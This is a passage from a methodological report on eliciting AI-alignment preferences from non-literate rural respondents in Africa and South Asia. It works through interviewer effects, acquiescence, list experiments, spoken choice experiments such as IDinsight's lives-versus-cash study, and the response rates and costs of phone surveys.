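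The average effect is only borderline significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The claim that familiar interviewers get more honest answers also assumes that people who misreport tend to give the socially accepted answer. Still, the finding gives a team some reason to send the same woman twice, first for a short talk about farming or children and then for the questions about secrecy.

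Evidence on how relatives who listen in affect answers is weaker. Hirmer and colleagues warn that women in Uganda may voice fewer opinions when men take part, and suggest keeping close relatives and village leaders out of group discussions and talking to them separately. Simply comparing women interviewed alone with women whose husbands stayed would not measure the effect of a husband's presence, because husbands who insist on staying probably differ from those who leave.

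*Measuring Norms and Enumerator Effects* (Álvarez-Aragón and Champeaux, 2024) compared ordinary home interviews in Benin with a method in which women sat apart in a room, each with her own tablet. This was meant to let them answer without relatives or an interviewer watching. A member of staff read every question and its possible answers aloud several times. Women who could not read chose among pictures, and a colour and number on each screen let the staff check that everyone was on the same question. The women who answered privately expressed less gender-equal views than those interviewed at home. For example, they were more likely to call housework a woman's job.

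If the private answers are the honest ones, face-to-face interviews with wives may overestimate support for their independence. But the women who used tablets were about to start a business course and receive a subsidy, while those interviewed at home were the comparison group, and this may have affected their answers. Women invited to the group sessions were also less likely to take part, especially if they had no mobile phone. Those who came were more likely to skip an optional question about domestic violence, so some women may find it easier to tell an interviewer about it than to answer on a tablet.

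### Why borrowed questionnaires fail

A team could instead use an existing psychological questionnaire, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is helpful." Laajaj and Macours tested this approach on more than 900 Kenyan farmers, who had six years of schooling on average. They interviewed the farmers twice, about three weeks apart, and measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

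Tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic scored 0.83, as good as in a classroom. Questions about personality and attitudes scored 0.54, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 in earlier studies, mostly from rich countries. Questions about farming knowledge scored only 0.31, perhaps because farmers guessed or the right answer varied from field to field. Non-literate or barely schooled people can clearly give consistent answers in an oral interview, but their consistency depends heavily on the subject, and even practical questions may not get consistent answers.

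Noise of this kind hides real patterns. If the errors are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

for any comparison with something the team measures perfectly, such as age. If the true correlation is 0.5, a score with a reliability of 0.54 will show 0.37. An analyst could easily conclude that old and young people disagree less than they do.

Laajaj and Macours also checked whether questions about the same trait went together, using a standard measure called Cronbach's alpha. For k questions whose answers have an average correlation of r with one another,

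alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Researchers usually want a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions about the same trait, of at least 0.7. For the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), alpha ranged from 0.31 to 0.51 in Kenya. Four questions with an average correlation of 0.1 would reach 0.31. When the researchers grouped questions by how strongly the answers correlated, the groups mixed questions meant to measure different traits. A repeat with 804 farmers in Colombia gave similar results.

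*Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (2019) examines 29 face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries and reports that common personality questions generally failed to measure the intended traits. The questions worked much better in internet surveys in the same countries. A questionnaire that an alignment team has validated online may therefore fail when an interviewer reads it to people who are offline.

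Personality traits may also cluster differently in some groups. UC Santa Barbara's *WEIRD Science* reports that anthropologists found two broad dimensions among the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, instead of the usual five. The two were prosociality and industriousness. That could reflect a real difference or the same faults of translation and response. Either way, a developer should not take a villager's score for "agreeableness" as evidence of how she wants a machine to behave. Her verdict on Halima and Yusuf and her reasons for it need much less interpretation.

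### How acquiescence creates false agreement

Suppose that interviewers read out two opposite statements, at different points in the interview:

- "If Yusuf asks, the machine should tell him what his wife wanted to know."
- "If Yusuf asks, the machine should keep what his wife wanted to know a secret."

Suppose 40 per cent of respondents agree with whatever they hear. The other 60 per cent answer according to their views, and four in ten of them want the machine to tell the husband. Then 64 per cent of all respondents (40 + 0.6 × 40) will agree with the first statement, that the machine should tell him, and 76 per cent (40 + 0.6 × 60) will agree with the second, that it should not. A team that asked only about the first would report that nearly two-thirds of villagers want the husband to know, and might write that into the assistant's principles, even though most of the people who expressed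 a real view want the opposite.

With both answers, the team can work backwards. If a is the share who agree with everything and t is the share of the rest who want the machine to tell,

agreement with "tell" = a + (1 − a) × t

agreement with "keep secret" = a + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

The two agreement rates add up to 1 + a, where a is the share of people who agree with everything. Since 0.64 + 0.76 = 1.40, a is 0.40, and t, the share of the remaining people who favour telling, is also 0.40. We still don't know what the people who agreed with everything would prefer. True support is 64 per cent if all of them favour telling and 24 per cent if none do. The interviewer should also ask anyone who agrees with both statements to explain, because she may have a consistent rule, such as telling the husband about a child's fever but not about injections.

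Acquiescence can also make a bad questionnaire look reliable. If some people agree with everything, answers to all the statements will correlate, and alpha will rise. In Kenya, a set of questions about the causes of poverty had a high alpha, but Laajaj and Macours suspect that this came more from people's habits of answering than from the questions measuring the same thing.

This habit is more common among people with lower social status, according to *Two Forms of Social Inequality in Students' Socio-Emotional Skills*. A team that compares online answers with village interviews may therefore mistake a difference in politeness for a difference in values.

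### Checks and what they cost

**Opposite statements** add only a little interview time, but people in the Kenyan pilot often found the reversed versions harder to understand, usually because they contained a negative. Wording such as "keep it a secret" is therefore better than "should not tell". To save time and avoid seeming to repeat herself, the interviewer can read one version to a random half of respondents and the other to the rest. The arithmetic above still gives the overall rate of acquiescence, but researchers can no longer tell which people it affects.

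**Repeat interviews** detect guessing. If some respondents choose between two answers at random, half of them will change their answer by the next visit. So when 20 per cent of all respondents switch, up to 40 per cent may have been guessing, though some may have changed their minds after talking to neighbours. Repeating every interview would nearly double the cost of fieldwork, so it makes sense to revisit a random tenth of respondents. The team should randomly assign some of them to the same interviewer and some to a new one, so that it can separate guessing from the interviewer's effect on answers.

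**Random assignment of interviewers** reveals their influence on answers. *Who Guards the Data?* describes a practical way to do this, which is to assign interviewers to villages at random and then assign respondents in each village to the interviewers there. This requires more travel but no extra interviews, and language and sex limit who can interview whom. In Kenya, about 75 per cent of interviews followed the random plan.

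Interviewers must also not choose whom they interview. In a survey of a Nairobi settlement described in *The Perils of Straying from Protocol* (Ngongo, Frick and colleagues, 2015), three interviewers could go to the closest neighbour when nobody was home. The two women were 2.8 and 7.7 times less likely than the man to talk with poor residents, so the interviewers' results differed partly because they had met different people.

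**List experiments** let people admit to something without anyone knowing that they did. A random half of respondents hear four harmless statements, such as "I have travelled to the capital," and say how many are true of them, but not which. The other half hear the same four plus a sensitive one, "I have hidden a health matter from my husband." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 per cent of the women have hidden a health matter. A respondent who finds it hard to keep count can hold beans in her pocket and drop one for each true statement.

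Baseler and colleagues cite an estimate that a list experiment needs about 14 times as many respondents as a direct question to be equally precise. A list experiment with 1,000 respondents would therefore be about as precise as a direct question put to 71 people, with a margin of error of nearly 12 percentage points. They also note that list experiments about sexual behaviour have often failed tests of internal consistency.

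**Garbling** loses less information. A device records a random share of answers as "yes", whatever the respondent said, so a recorded yes doesn't prove that she said yes. If the device does this to 20 per cent of answers and 44 per cent are recorded as yes, the true figure is (44 − 20) / 0.8, or 30 per cent. In Bangladesh, this method increased reports of harassment at work. But the respondent has to understand and trust the device, which is hard for someone using a talking machine for the first time.

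A team with little money should probably use opposite statements for its two or three most important questions and assign interviewers by lot in every village. List experiments are worth the cost only if the survey is large and an honest answer could put someone in danger, as it might for a wife who hides contraceptive injections from her husband. For ordinary disagreements about how the assistant should behave, a second visit to a woman from a female interviewer she already knows is likely to reveal more than a list experiment.

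## Measuring trade-offs with spoken choices

Asking people whether the machine should tell Yusuf what his wife Halima asked shows how many favour secrecy, but not what they would give up for it. They may want the machine to keep Halima's secret and also to warn someone when she is in danger, and it can't always do both. To find out which matters more to them, the interviewer has to offer a choice in which each option has a drawback.

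Choosing between two options suits people who cannot read because they don't have to rate a feeling on a scale. Many participants in Sierra Leone found such rating hard, even with a picture of a staircase. The method also suits developers because a record of which option a person judged better is already preference data. Economists call a planned series of these choices a discrete choice experiment.

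The closest precedent for alignment is a 2019 study in which the research organization IDinsight asked low-income people in Ghana and Kenya to weigh saving children's lives against giving families cash. GiveWell, a US nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, paid for the study and used it to revise its "moral weights", the numbers it uses to compare different kinds of good. These weights matter because GiveWell directed $397 million to health and development programs in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*.

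### Designing a choice for listeners

A discrete choice experiment describes each option by a few attributes and varies them. A team might describe health assistants by whether a husband can learn what his wife asked, whether the assistant calls a nurse in an emergency, and whether it costs money. Two versions of each attribute give eight possible assistants and 28 pairs. Five attributes with three versions each would give 243 assistants and 29,403 pairs. Someone reading a table can compare two options on five attributes, but a listener would have to remember ten facts. A spoken experiment should therefore have two or three attributes, and the options in a pair should differ on only two of them, so that each option is better on one.

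Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, explain how they adapted these tasks for the people in IDinsight's study. Interviewers showed each program as a set of symbols. A printed list of prices from another part of the survey did not work for people who could not read, so interviewers accepted any sum a respondent named. The training on risk began with a lottery because almost everyone already had some sense of chance.

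Two tests check whether people understand the task. In a dominance test, one option is better in every respect, such as a program that saves 500 people when the other saves 100 of the same age. In a consistency test, the interviewer repeats a choice later in the survey. Someone who picks the worse option may have misunderstood, or may have a reason the designers missed, so the interviewer should ask why before the team discards any answers.

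Redfern and colleagues recommend running a new pilot in every location and language. Their own pilot showed that the two local languages in Ghana did not distinguish clearly enough between a medicine and a vaccine. People also became more emotional and engaged less with the question when the number of lives varied widely, so the programs in the cash experiment saved either five or six children.

### Lives against cash in Ghana and Kenya

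Between May and September 2019, researchers interviewed 1,820 people from poor households in two Kenyan counties and two Ghanaian districts. They picked these areas for their poverty, child mortality and religious diversity, then chose villages and urban communities at random. Community leaders helped identify poor households, and the researchers randomly decided whether to interview a man or a woman in each. Of the respondents, 44 per cent could read and write (68 per cent in Kenya and 19 per cent in Ghana).

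The survey first asked respondents to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years. They said how much of their own money they would pay, in small instalments, for a medicine that cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. Economists estimate the "value of a statistical life" by dividing this amount by the reduction in risk. If people would pay $200 to reduce their risk by 5 in 1,000, the value is $200 / 0.005, or $40,000.

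Respondents in the choice experiments decided for their community, so that their own poverty did not limit their answers. As worded in IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019), Program A saves six children under five and gives $1,000 each to five extremely poor families. Program B saves five children and gives $1,000 each to a larger number of families, which varied between questions. If a respondent kept choosing the extra child, the interviewer raised the number of families to 1,000 and then to 10,000, a total of $10 million in cash. A second experiment offered programs that saved between 100 and 500 people of different ages.

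Most people passed the tests. In the cash experiment, 95 per cent chose the better option in the dominance test and 92 per cent made the same choice when they heard it again. In the age experiment, the figures were 97 and 85 per cent. Only 63 per cent passed the checks for the question about paying for medicine, which depends on small probabilities. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that just 34 per cent could say at first which is the larger risk of death, 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000. (The journal article's table gives 84 per cent for this question, which is hard to square with its text.)

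Literacy does not explain who passed the checks on probability. In Ghana, 72 per cent of respondents passed, compared with 54 per cent in Kenya, although far fewer of the Ghanaian respondents could read. The interviewers or the translations may have been better in Ghana, but Redfern and colleagues do not test this.

### The price of a life, and people who refused to name one

In the cash experiment, 54 per cent of respondents switched to the cash program once it helped enough families. Another 8 per cent chose cash throughout, and 38 per cent chose the extra child even over 10,000 payments.

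To turn these choices into a price, Redfern and colleagues used a formula with the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, except that each program's score is the sum of what it provides:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₁ × L + b₂ × C)))

L is the number of extra children that program A saves, and C is the number of extra families it pays, which is negative if it pays fewer. The weights b₁ and b₂ measure how much each child saved and each family paid matters. People value the programs equally when the two terms cancel, so b₁/b₂ is the number of payments that people value as much as one child's life.

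The estimate was 91 payments, or about $91,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly $5,000 to $178,000. The estimate for Kenya was 15 payments and for Ghana 201, but Ghana's standard error was nearly seven times its estimate. In Ghana, 52 per cent of respondents never switched, so no number of payments made the two programs equally popular, and the data were insufficient for a precise estimate.

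Unlike the median, the average depends heavily on the value the analyst assigns to people who never switch. According to GiveWell, about half of those who switched did so at an implied value of $30,000 or less. Together with the people who always chose cash, they make up about 35 per cent of respondents, so the median must be above $30,000. It is still a value at which at least one respondent switched.

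In the age experiment, if saving a child under five counts as 1, saving someone aged 5 to 18 counted as 0.79, someone aged 19 to 40 as 0.11, and someone over 40 as −0.71. Taken literally, the negative value would mean that saving someone over 40 is harmful. Nobody argued for this in interviews, and Redfern and colleagues interpreted the value as a strong preference for saving the young. The formula can produce a negative value when people almost never choose one group.

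People had different reasons for refusing to trade a life for cash. Some thought the comparison was morally wrong. A woman in Migori, Kenya, said that life "cannot be valued using cash". Others doubted that the money would reach families or that families would use it well. Their refusals reflect beliefs about cash programs and are little evidence of how much they value a life. GiveWell suspects that some people also feared looking callous.

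A developer would face the same problem if every villager said the assistant must never reveal a wife's questions. When everyone prefers one response, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores in the Bradley-Terry model is infinite. In practice, training produces a finite gap, so other considerations can outweigh the rule. If people's reasons show that they mean an absolute rule, the developer should write it down as a principle.

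*Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes IDinsight's attempt to reduce these refusals in 2025 pilots in Kenya and India. Interviewers asked people to explain the question back, gave them time to think, and read out scripts meant to make hypothetical answers more realistic. None of this made people's preferences more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of respondents still refused to accept any number of cash payments in place of a child's life, close to the 24 per cent who refused in Kenya in 2019.

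Choices between health and cash also failed on other subjects. Many people would not name any number of payments that mattered more than reducing anaemia in children. Nearly everyone rejected any option that left a young woman without access to family planning, however much cash it offered. IDinsight now recommends asking people what they would pay and also suggests trying group discussion.

This is a serious warning for a study of Halima's injections. People may more readily accept a choice between two things the assistant might say, because it does not put a price on contraception, but these pilots did not test that. An alignment team should let people reject both options and count how many do. If most people reject both, the team should change the method before the main survey.

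### What GiveWell did with the answers

Before the study, GiveWell relied on its staff's judgement. They valued preventing the death of a child under five 48 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year, and preventing the death of someone older 85 times as much. Respondents' willingness to pay implied weights of 143 for children under five and 118 for older people, and the choice experiments implied 318 and 167. In November 2019, GiveWell set both weights at 100.

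Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) says GiveWell based its weight of 100 for a young child on a staff figure of 47 and a survey figure of 230, the average of the survey's two estimates. The weight moved less than a third of the way from the staff figure to the survey figure. GiveWell gave no formula. It called the weights provisional and used round numbers to show that they were imprecise. It said that the survey and separate arguments for valuing health more highly had determined the direction of the change.

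It is unclear how much money this moved. IDinsight says respondents' preferences led GiveWell to give more to health charities, but GiveWell reported in 2019 that the new weights had no major effect on that year's recommended allocations.

A year later, GiveWell (2020) was more critical, saying it did not "really trust the results" as a coherent picture of what people wanted. For example, respondents seemed to value children of seven and eight much more than those of six or nine, probably because the samples for each age were small. GiveWell also said that values above $10 million did not help in allocating money, and worried that some answers might rest on opinions it fundamentally disagreed with.

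GiveWell then asked about 70 of its largest donors how they would weigh deaths at different ages. In its new age weights, the donors' answers counted for 60 per cent and one staff member's earlier weights for 10 per cent. The other 30 per cent came from a standard measure of years of life lost, which GiveWell used partly in place of the earlier survey, whose figures were too uneven across ages. But the average value of a life compared with income stayed at 100, the figure that the earlier survey had helped to set.

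By July 2025, the weight was 134 for a five-year-old, 84 for a newborn and 86 for a forty-year-old. GiveWell (2025) calls its approach unsatisfactory and says it lacks a clear rationale. GiveWell paid $299,083 for the 2025 pilots. Its *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025) gives a 70 per cent chance that GiveWell would fund another full survey, but only a 15 per cent chance that such a survey would change its ratio of lives to income by more than half. IDinsight understands that GiveWell will collect more data on preferences. According to GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026), it arranged in July 2026 for IDinsight and IPA to manage $6 million to $20 million of field surveys over three years. These surveys could include questions about preferences.

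In Coyne's terms, GiveWell treated the answers as evidence and gave respondents no authority over its decision. The large standard errors were a good reason for caution. But an answer the funder finds inconvenient or disagrees with may still be what people think. An AI developer should decide before the fieldwork how much weight the answers will carry and which faults would justify discounting them. Otherwise it can too easily find flaws in whichever results it dislikes.

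### How random answers make values look weaker

Some respondents will lose track of the options and pick one at random. If a share q of people do this, and a share p of the rest prefer response A, then

observed share choosing A = (1 − q) × p + q/2

Suppose 80 per cent of villagers prefer secrecy, but 30 per cent of all villagers choose between the two options at random, whatever their preference. The share choosing secrecy in the survey will be 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50, or 71 per cent. The Bradley-Terry gap, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share choosing secrecy, falls from 1.39 to 0.90.

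| Share answering at random | Observed support, if true support is 80% | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 77% | 1.21 |
| 30% | 71% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 |

A harder way of asking makes a group's values look weaker than they are, because more people answer at random. Suppose 80 per cent of villagers want secrecy and 80 per cent of internet users want the machine to tell the husband. With equal numbers from each group, secrecy should get 50 per cent support. If 30 per cent of the villagers answer at random and none of the internet users do, measured support for secrecy falls to 71 per cent among villagers and 45.5 per cent overall. A reward model trained on the combined data would then favour the internet users' choice only because they had an easier task.

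Random answers do less harm to estimates of a trade-off than to a reward model. At the point where people switch from choosing lives to choosing cash, they are evenly split. Random answers leave that split at 50 per cent, so the estimated switching point does not move. But a reward model learns from the size of the gap between the shares choosing each option, and random answers shrink that gap.

IDinsight's tests give a rough idea of q. In the age experiment, 15 per cent of people changed their answer when they heard the same choice again. As with repeat interviews, this means that up to twice that share, or 30 per cent, may have been guessing. Only 3 per cent failed the dominance test, which implies that about 6 per cent were guessing, but that question was much easier than a real choice.

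If the team knows q, it can correct the result:

p = (observed share − q/2) / (1 − q)

The correction raises an observed 71 per cent to 80 per cent if q is 0.3, but only to 72 per cent if q is 0.06. It also widens the margin of error, by a factor of 1.43 when q is 0.3. The team should therefore publish the raw share alongside a range of corrected figures.

A study could instead drop everyone who fails a test, as Redfern and colleagues did. But this removes 12 per cent of respondents from the cash experiment and 18 per cent from the age experiment, and it biases the result if their values differ from those of the respondents who remain.

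None of this arithmetic works if people make mistakes in the same direction. In an early test, 37 per cent of people answered a question about risk correctly, and GiveWell asked whether this was worse than guessing. IDinsight replied in *Responses to GiveWell Questions* (2019) that people without the necessary maths tend to choose the wrong answer.

### When people choose the last thing they heard

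Spoken answers can also bias the results, because some people choose the last answer they heard. If the interviewer always plays the secretive answer last, these choices will look like support for secrecy.

Suppose 20 per cent of people choose whatever they heard last, and 80 per cent of the rest prefer secrecy. Then 64 per cent of people (0.8 × 80) choose secrecy when it comes first, and 84 per cent (64 + 20) when it comes last. If the order is random, the average is 74 per cent. The 20-point difference between the two orders is the share of people who chose by position, provided they all favoured the last answer.

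Randomizing the order removes the advantage of coming last, but the result is 74 per cent, still below the true 80. People who choose by position now affect the result exactly as random guessers do, so the same correction applies, with q = 0.2.

The team's tablet should pick the order of the two choices separately for each pair and record it. When the interviewer repeats a pair as a consistency test, she should reverse the order, so that someone who always picks the last answer will contradict herself. The order of the pairs should vary too, because the first story can influence how people hear the next. Redfern and colleagues say the order of the choices was random in the 2019 study, but GiveWell's 2025 grant page says it was not.

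### Comparing two spoken AI answers

The same method works for two recordings of what an assistant might say, but they have to be short. At about 150 words a minute, a 200-word chatbot reply takes 80 seconds to play, and a pair takes nearly three minutes. Psychologists commonly estimate that adults can keep about four separate items in mind at once, though most of the evidence comes from people with schooling. IDinsight's question about lives and cash already contained four numbers, and respondents had pictures to help them.

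A sensible starting point is to limit each answer to one or two sentences, at most 25 words or ten seconds, and to have the two answers differ in only one way. The pilot can test the length limit by asking people to retell both answers. If many can't, the answers are too long. The same speaker should record both at the same speed, so that people don't choose an answer for its nicer voice.

The interviewer puts down two picture cards, a drum and a pot, to give people an easy way to refer to each answer. She could say:

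> Halima and Yusuf live in another village. Halima asks a talking machine about the injection that stops pregnancy. That evening, Yusuf asks the machine what she wanted to know. I will play two answers it could give him, then play both again. The drum is for this answer: "Halima asked about the injection that stops pregnancy. You can talk about it with her." The pot is for this answer: "I do not repeat what people ask me. You can talk about it with her." Please tell me each answer in your own words. Which one should the machine give Yusuf? You can also say that both are bad, or both are equally good. Are you very sure or a little sure? Why did you choose that?

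The recordings end with the same sentence, so they differ only in whether the machine reveals the question. The tablet should randomize which answer goes with which card, in case people choose the drum card because they like drums. It should also randomize which answer comes first.

Before this pair, the interviewer plays a practice pair about when to plant maize. In the dominance test, someone asks the machine where the nearest clinic is, and one answer names a place that everyone knows has no clinic.

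A later pair can measure a trade-off without mentioning money. One machine keeps everyone's questions secret, so Halima will not learn that Yusuf has asked about treatment for an infection he could pass to her. The other tells husbands and wives what each has asked, so Halima will learn about the infection, but Yusuf will learn about the injection. The team can then compare each person's choice with their choice in the first pair.

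Short recordings cannot show whether people like long answers, or how they would react to an assistant after a week of use. The team can divide a longer reply into steps and test them one at a time, for example by having people choose whether the assistant should ask about a child's symptoms before giving advice. It should also record "both are bad" separately from "both are equally good", because a developer who treated both as ties could train a model to give an answer that everyone had rejected.

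## Phone surveys with recorded questions or live callers

A computer can phone people, play recordings of the two answers that the AI could give Yusuf, and let them choose one with the keypad. This method is called interactive voice response (IVR). In a live phone interview, a person reads the questions instead. Both methods usually cost less than home visits. Most surveys that have tried IVR reached few non-literate people, even though it requires no reading. None of the surveys in this section asked how AI should behave.

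### From dialling to a key press

The computer calls phone numbers from a list, which may come from an earlier survey, or generates numbers by adding random digits to mobile network prefixes. Someone who picks up hears a greeting, chooses a language, and then hears who is calling and why. They press a key if they agree to take part. They answer each question by pressing a digit, which the computer stores before playing the next question. Many surveys send participants a little phone credit at the end.

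For the couple's case, the recording might say, "If the machine should tell Yusuf, press 1. If it should keep Halima's question to itself, press 3." The surveys in *A study in Bangladesh, Colombia, and Uganda on creating and retaining mobile* mostly used 1 for yes and 3 for no, perhaps because people are less likely to confuse keys that aren't next to each other.

In *Survey research with a random digit dial national mobile phone sample*, L'Engle, Sefa and colleagues (2018) tested several versions of their survey before calling people across Ghana. More people stayed on the line when the greeting was in Twi, the most widely spoken local language, and named the Ghana Health Service. A short, plain introduction worked better than a longer one with an emotional appeal. Offering age groups also worked better than having people key in their exact age.

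Even people who can read may struggle with the keypad. *Real-time Automated Surveys among Low-literate Masses using Voice-based Telephone Services*, by Raza, Razaq and colleagues, describes an earlier test with 150 teachers in rural Uganda. Most of them could not use a keypad survey without training. They had to take the phone away from their ear to press a key, and some mistook the recording for a live person.

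A live caller avoids this problem because people tell her their answers. She can also explain a question, pass the call to a colleague who speaks another language, or call back in the evening. But like any interviewer, she may influence the answers. A recording sounds the same to everyone, and a wife can answer by keypad without the person sitting next to her hearing her answer. With a keypad, though, researchers can't tell who pressed the key. If a family shares one phone, one member may answer a question meant for another.

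### Who answered in Nigeria

*In Search of the Optimal Mode for Mobile Phone Surveys* (Lau, Cronberg and colleagues, 2019) compares three phone surveys of Nigerian adults with the country's 2013 Demographic and Health Survey, which used home visits. All three phone surveys dialled or texted random numbers.

| | Home visits | Live calls | IVR | Text messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 99% | 15% | 3% | 0.2% |
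| No schooling | 39% | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Women | 53% | 33% | 28% | 36% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 17% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Living in a village | 57% | 19% | 24% | 21% |
| Say they read "very well" | no data | no data | 81% | 85% |

The 99 per cent rate is for households, and the rate for individual interviews was 95 to 97 per cent. The computer called 97,092 numbers to get 1,818 complete interactive voice response (IVR) interviews. The text-message survey needed 1.8 million numbers to get 2,759 complete interviews, partly because it offered each person only English and one other language.

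Live callers got five times the response rate of the recordings but reached an even smaller share of people without schooling. Lau and colleagues had expected the opposite. The live survey took place a year earlier and had 86 questions, compared with 12 in the recorded survey, so the two are not perfectly comparable. Still, a higher response rate evidently does not guarantee a more representative sample.

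The literacy figures are more discouraging. People who answered the recorded calls (IVR) were nearly as likely to describe themselves as good readers as people who answered by text message, who had to be able to read. At most 19 per cent of the IVR sample, or about 345 people, could have been non-literate, and that figure includes everyone who said they read "somewhat well".

Lau and colleagues could check one answer against official results. In the 2015 presidential election, 32 per cent of adults voted, but 68 per cent of IVR respondents said they had. Weighting the sample by age, sex, schooling and village residence made the estimate less accurate, raising it to 72 per cent. It also made the estimate less precise. The weights had a design effect of 3.1, so the 1,818 interviews were only as informative as about 590 unweighted ones.

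The survey may have reached people who were unusually keen on politics, whatever their age or schooling. Some respondents may also have said they voted when they hadn't, an error that weighting can't correct. Golden, Gulzar and Sonnet (2025), in *Press 1 for Roads*, report that 86 per cent of the male household heads they surveyed in north-west Pakistan said they had voted in an election with a turnout of 53 per cent.

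### Why 481 interviews would take over 200,000 numbers

The starkest comparison between recordings and live callers comes from Pakistan. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap*, a working paper by Avdeenko, Gaertner and colleagues (2023), followed 12,017 people in rural areas who had received help from one of two charities. Everyone had already given a live phone interview. For the next three rounds, the researchers randomly assigned 35 per cent to live callers, 15 per cent to recorded calls, and the rest to one recorded call and two live ones.

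The share of people who complete an interview is the product of three rates:

share completing = share picking up × share of those agreeing × share of those finishing

Live calls produced interviews from about 73 per cent of numbers (0.79 × 0.965 × 0.956). Recorded calls produced them from about 0.23 per cent (0.34 × 0.077 × 0.089), so a team using recorded calls would need a little over 200,000 numbers to get 481 interviews.

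The figure of 481 is the point at which the two methods cost the same. Recorded calls cost $2,582 to set up, and then $29.63 for each completed interview because so many calls failed. Live calls cost $16,626 to set up but only $0.43 for each further interview. For n completed interviews, the costs are equal when

2,582 + 29.63n = 16,626 + 0.43n

which gives n = 481. Recorded calls are cheaper for smaller surveys, but few organizations that want a few hundred interviews have 200,000 numbers to call.

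Avdeenko and colleagues also calculate that a completed recorded interview cost $352, 88 times as much as a live one. Dividing their total spending by $352 gives only eight completed recorded interviews, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

The study's design also favoured the live callers. They earned money only for completed interviews, tried a number up to eight times and made some calls in the evening. The computer tried at most three times, between 8 am and 5 pm, and did not call back anyone who had picked up for even a second. The paper gives two figures, 35 and 56 per cent, for how often people picked up on a live caller's first attempt. With either figure, repeated attempts would explain much of the gap in pick-up rates.

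Persistence can't explain why so few people agreed to take part once they had picked up. When live callers later asked people why they had dropped a recorded call, half said they had been busy, 18 per cent said they had worried about losing phone credit and 16 per cent said they did not trust automated calls. Only about 3 per cent mentioned trouble with the keypad. More than three-quarters of the people who remembered getting a recorded call said they had not dropped it, but the computer registered consent from only about 8 per cent of those who picked up. Many people probably listened without pressing the key to consent.

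### Recorded calls that worked better

Ghana's national survey looks far more successful. In 27 days, L'Engle and colleagues collected 9,469 complete interviews and 3,547 partial ones, at an estimated $4.95 each, and reported a response rate of 31 per cent. The rate excludes more than a million numbers they classed as ineligible. Most of these never connected, and many were probably unassigned, so there is a good case for excluding them. But 111,402 of the excluded calls connected and ended without a valid choice, some because people quickly hung up. Counting them all as non-responses would lower the response rate to about 8 per cent.

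The Ghanaian sample also underrepresented women and people with no education. Two-thirds of respondents were men, and 10 per cent had no education, compared with 29 per cent in the census. Even so, some answers came close to those from home visits three years earlier. In the phone survey, 34 per cent of household members had slept under a mosquito net the night before, compared with 36 per cent in the earlier survey. Weekly television viewing differed much more, at 81 per cent compared with 55 per cent.

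**Job trainees in Pakistan.** Raza and his co-authors called about 67,000 people who had taken vocational courses, to check their phone numbers and find out whether some of them had jobs. The calls came from an unfamiliar number. About 45,500 people answered, and a quarter of those pressed a key.

Live callers then asked a random sample of the people called the same questions. About 70 per cent of the key presses they checked matched the answers people gave the live callers. The worst mismatch was among 60 people who had pressed "no" when asked whether they or someone they knew had recently completed training. Of these, 39 now said that they had received training. Some had misunderstood the instructions, and others thought that a relative had answered the call. Five said the course had been so poor that it hardly counted, so the computer had recorded their judgement of the course as a factual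 "no".

In *A novel automated participant-recorded dietary data collection method*, O'Meara, Wellard and colleagues (2026) tested recorded calls with 156 randomly chosen women in rural Uganda, many of whom had low literacy. After training, the women pressed keys to report which kinds of food they had eaten in the past 24 hours. About 74 per cent completed the call. The researchers compared their answers with records from observers who had weighed the women's food that day.

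The two methods gave similar estimates of the share of women who consumed unhealthy drinks, 32.8 per cent and 31.9 per cent. But the agreement score for individual women was only 0.43 out of 1. Given these percentages, that score implies that about one woman in four had a key press that contradicted her food record. These errors largely cancelled out in the overall percentages. A team that only needs a percentage could accept this, but a reward model that learns from each person's choices would learn from the errors too.

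**Voters in Pakistan.** Golden and her co-authors had interviewers visit about 14,400 male household heads and collect their phone numbers. Some of these men then got a recorded call in which their provincial politician asked what he should focus on. About 73 per cent picked up, around half were still listening when he asked the question, and 17 per cent pressed a key. The men who pressed a key had roughly the same schooling and income as the full sample, so keypad surveys don't always favour educated people. The study included no women, because most of the women the team approached in a pilot would not share a number or had no regular use of a phone.

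The politicians typically offered three choices: education and health, development works such as roads, or legislation. A quarter of the men who answered chose legislation, which rarely came up when people met their politician in person. Golden and colleagues take this as a sign that the calls let people voice concerns about policy. The menu may also have contributed, since a man who pressed a key at random would have chosen legislation a third of the time. Similarly, a team that offers villagers three principles for a health assistant will find some support for each, even one that nobody would have suggested unprompted.

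*Exploring barriers to IVR surveys and the effectiveness of human follow-up calls* (Tweheyo, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1.9 per cent of 23,288 recorded calls in Uganda led to a complete interview. Live callers then rang people who had not answered or had soon hung up. A quarter of those who had hung up said they had not understood the instructions. Most people who talked to a live caller agreed to try the recorded survey again, and 45 per cent of the 1,000 who received it completed it.

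This second attempt missed many of the people the live callers had reached. The live callers interviewed 174 people without schooling, but only 41, about 24 per cent, later completed the recorded survey. The figure was 35 per cent for people with primary schooling and 53 per cent for those who had been to university. This is the clearest sign in these studies that the keypad itself puts off people with little education, even after someone has explained the survey and given them a chance to ask questions.

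The table shows how much the results varied.

| Study | Contact before the recorded call | Questions | Share of numbers or people that gave answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avdeenko and colleagues, Pakistan | Live phone interview | 11, on work and health | 0.2% |
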